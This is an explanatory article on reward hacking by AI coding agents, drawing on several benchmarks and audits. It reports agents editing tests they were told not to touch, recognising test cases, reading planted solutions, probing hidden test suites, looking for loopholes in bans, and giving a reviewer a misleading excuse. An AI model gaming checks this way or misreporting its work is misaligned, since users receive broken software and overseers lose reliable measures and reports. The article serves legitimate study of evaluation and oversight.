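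Deliberate exploits like this were rare in *SpecBench*. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count both kinds of failure as reward hacking, and both leave the user with broken software and a perfect or nearly perfect test report. But the database may have been the best the agent could do. Weaker models had larger gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, which suggests that many of the gaps come from lack of skill.

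### How often do coding agents exploit the tests?

A benchmark can separate cheating from lack of skill by using tests that can't be passed honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the task description, for example by changing an expected result from 2 to 3. They told agents to follow the description, and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, so any pass meant the agent had disregarded its instructions.

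GPT-5 passed 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks when one expected value in the tests was wrong and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9% when one value was wrong. Some of the passes could be excused as reasonable guesses, since tests are arguably often more reliable than descriptions in real projects. That would not excuse the passes where agents edited the test files after being told not to, or changed how the program compares values so that contradictory tests would both pass.

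Newer models do this too. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on *ImpossibleBench*, and all four cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another reward hacking benchmark, the same models cheated at most 2% of the time. A model's cheating rate on one benchmark therefore can't describe how much it cheats in general.

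The effect of task difficulty on hacking also varies between benchmarks. Roth and colleagues put reference solutions and tests where agents could find them, and saw more hacking on harder tasks. Zhong and colleagues saw more hacking on easier tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, where no honest solution can pass. A possible explanation is that agents are more likely to use a leaked answer when an honest solution takes more work, while in *ImpossibleBench* an agent may need to understand the code before it can cheat.

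Cheating can also make it hard to measure what a model is able to do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried in June to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. The estimate depends on how METR scores those attempts:

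| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried.

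Agents can exploit data as well as tests. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) asked seven agents to improve the predictions of machine-learning programs, and planted shortcuts that raised the score on public data but failed on hidden data. In one task, the agent could look up values from related rows in the training data instead of predicting them. Language-model judges classified 57.1% of the results as reward hacking. Six of the seven agents had named the shortcut or questioned their own method in most of the runs that both judges classified this way. A clearer task description may not help an agent that already knows its solution is not what the user wants.

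### Tests can be wrong in both directions

Early benchmarks for code generation had too few tests. HumanEval has 164 tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each, according to *Enhancing LLM Code Generation* (2025). *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which uses a language model and alters existing inputs to generate more. The survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) reports that EvalPlus made the test set 81 times as large, and that measured pass rates fell by 13.6% to 15.3% on average. The extra tests exposed wrong programs that had counted as correct. A set 47 times smaller than the full one was about as effective, so the choice of tests matters more than the number.

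Adding tests can't fix a benchmark whose existing tests reject correct programs. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 often-failed tasks it examined, or at least 16% of all 500 tasks. One task came from a code change that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The description mentions only one, but the tests check all three, so an agent that does exactly what the description requires will fail.

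A model can pass tests that are too strict if it has memorized the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning mentioned release notes that included the parameter's name. Such tests can therefore favour a model that was trained on the solution over one that has only the task description.

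They also increase the share of passing programs that are wrong. If the tests in the earlier calculation reject half of all right programs, this share rises from 17% to 29% for a task with *p* at 10%.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. Software flagged 286 of its 731 tasks for closer review. In that review, OpenAI, using AI agents for help, judged 200 of them broken, and experienced engineers judged 249 broken. The engineers cited tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

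The best reported model on this benchmark passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 105. Weak tests, lucky guesses, memorized solutions or copying could explain these passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

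### The next unblocked strategy

Even if every new test is correct, an agent may respond with a slightly different exploit. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains why. Suppose a system's criterion ranks option *X* highest, and the designers add a penalty to exclude it. The next-best option may be the one most similar to *X* that avoids the penalty, because whatever made *X* score well probably makes that option score well too. For example, if the organiser forbids programs that contain copies of the test lists, a program could recognise the same lists by their length and first number.

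The argument applies only when the system searches for whatever scores well, there are too many variations to list, and the designers can't state exactly what they want. It applies to most programs that take a list or a file, but not to a function whose only input is one of the 16 seller codes, because 16 correct tests cover every case.

In an early example, Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat used to design fleets for a naval wargame, found that damaged warships could swap places with ships held back from battle. The tournament's directors changed the rules to make this less effective, but according to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one of the new loopholes, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet.

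Zhong and colleagues saw something similar when they made the test files read-only. The restriction was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests, but it could not stop agents from writing code that recognised the test cases, a method that OpenAI's models already used.

### Would a broader rule help?

Instead of forbidding each exploit separately, a designer can forbid cheating in general. Roth and colleagues compared rules of both kinds. They put a directory with the reference solution and the tests in each of 89 tasks, and software recorded whether the agent opened those files. These are the percentages of runs in which it did:

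| Added instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 44.9 | 47.7 |
| Avoid solving the task in an unintended way | 15.9 | 17.4 | 11.8 | 25.0 | 59.8 |
| Don't exploit a possible information leak | 5.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 52.3 |
| Don't open files with solutions or tests | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| Don't read this particular directory | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 16.3 |

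The general rule in the second row roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Roth and colleagues consider this the most realistic condition, because a designer who doesn't know about an exploit can't name it. The first row is harder to interpret because some of these agents may not have known that the files were off limits. The note in the directory describes its contents but doesn't forbid reading them.

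The zeros in the last row don't prove that specific bans work, because the software recorded only the use of the planted files. An agent that switched to another exploit would count as honest. Some agents also looked for gaps in the ban. After running files from the directory, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading them but not running them.

A broad rule helped less in *BAITBENCH*, where Prasad and colleagues warned agents against several kinds of shortcut, including the ones they had planted in two of the three tasks. Reward hacking fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the improvement. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it made no difference. In *ImpossibleBench*, the strictest instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on short problems, but only from 66% to 54% on larger ones. Instructions clearly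 affect cheating, but a rule that works on one kind of task may not work on another.

A more ambitious idea is for the system to infer the general rule from several patches. A cleaning robot that has been told not to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones should conclude that it must not break any vase. None of these experiments tests whether a coding agent can learn from a few forbidden exploits to avoid exploits of a different kind.

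### Hidden tests

Hiding the tests makes it harder to aim at them. In *ImpossibleBench*, this reduced cheating to almost zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Developers can keep some tests visible and hold others back, as Zhao and colleagues did. In *BAITBENCH*, hidden data exposed the shortcuts clearly. On the two tasks that measured prediction error, the median increase in error from public to hidden data was 1.005 for results judged to be hacked and 0.012 for the rest. (The judges had seen both scores, so this doesn't confirm their verdicts independently.)

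Developers could also make the visible tests as hard to pass as the hidden ones. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap for the database task fell from 35 percentage points to 9, but the gap for the compiler grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely changed. The added tests helped when the agent could do the work but the original visible tests didn't require it. The compiler may have been too hard for the agent.

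Hidden tests gradually stop being hidden if developers keep using the results to choose between programs, because each result reveals a little about the tests. An agent may also find them. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. Hidden tests also can't cover a requirement that nobody has thought of, such as removing the 0 that the ticket scanner writes.

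### Uncertainty about the reward

Inverse reward design treats a written reward as evidence of what its author wants, and an agent could treat tests the same way. If a test contradicted the description, the agent would notice that the test might be a mistake and ask about it instead of finding a way to pass it.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a task for human attention. On tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original tasks. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. This measure is simple and useful, but it relies on an instruction and a visible contradiction. These experiments didn't test the part of the proposal in which a coding agent estimates for itself how far to trust the tests, or becomes cautious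 when they don't cover something important.

### Stopping the search earlier

Limiting the number of attempts can help even when each attempt costs nothing. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with *p* at 50%, and half are hard, with *p* at 0.1%. Suppose also that *q* is 2% for both, and that accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good. The agent solves most of the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts are increasingly on hard tasks, where nearly every program that passes is wrong. The agent should stop after five attempts in this example, because a sixth would do more harm than good on average. Stroebl and colleagues similarly found that the best number of attempts was often below ten.

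For agents that revise their work, the evidence is less clear. Allowing several submissions in *ImpossibleBench* raised the average success rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. In *SpecBench*, longer searches didn't close the gap between visible and hidden scores, and the worst gaps often grew. A search limit might have preserved the genuine compiler if it had taken effect before the fake one appeared. But nothing in the visible scores indicated that the search should stop then, and stopping earlier on another task could discard a real improvement.

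### Human review

Human reviewers can object to things that no test covers. In a March study, METR (2026) found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The Decoder reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to comments. A rejected change isn't necessarily an exploit, since the maintainers were deciding whether the code was good enough for their project.

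A reviewer who catches 90% of wrong programs and never rejects a right one has the same effect as tests that reduce *q* from 2% to 0.2%. If 10% of attempts are right, the share of wrong programs among those accepted falls from 17% to 2%. If 0.1% are right, it falls only from 95% to 67%. Real reviewers will often do worse, because people overlook many failures in AI-written code.

Language models can review more code than people can, but they miss exploits too. When Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models to look for cheating, the models caught 86% to 89% of cases on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on larger ones. In one case, an agent wrote code that contradicted the task but matched the faulty test, and the reviewing model accepted its explanation that this was for compatibility with older versions.

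METR finds the cheating it saw in GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring, because the model cheated fairly openly and OpenAI's monitoring had also caught incidents of misbehaviour. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. Similarly, a developer who adds a check for every failure and then finds fewer failures cannot tell from that alone whether the agent has improved or its remaining exploits are harder to see.
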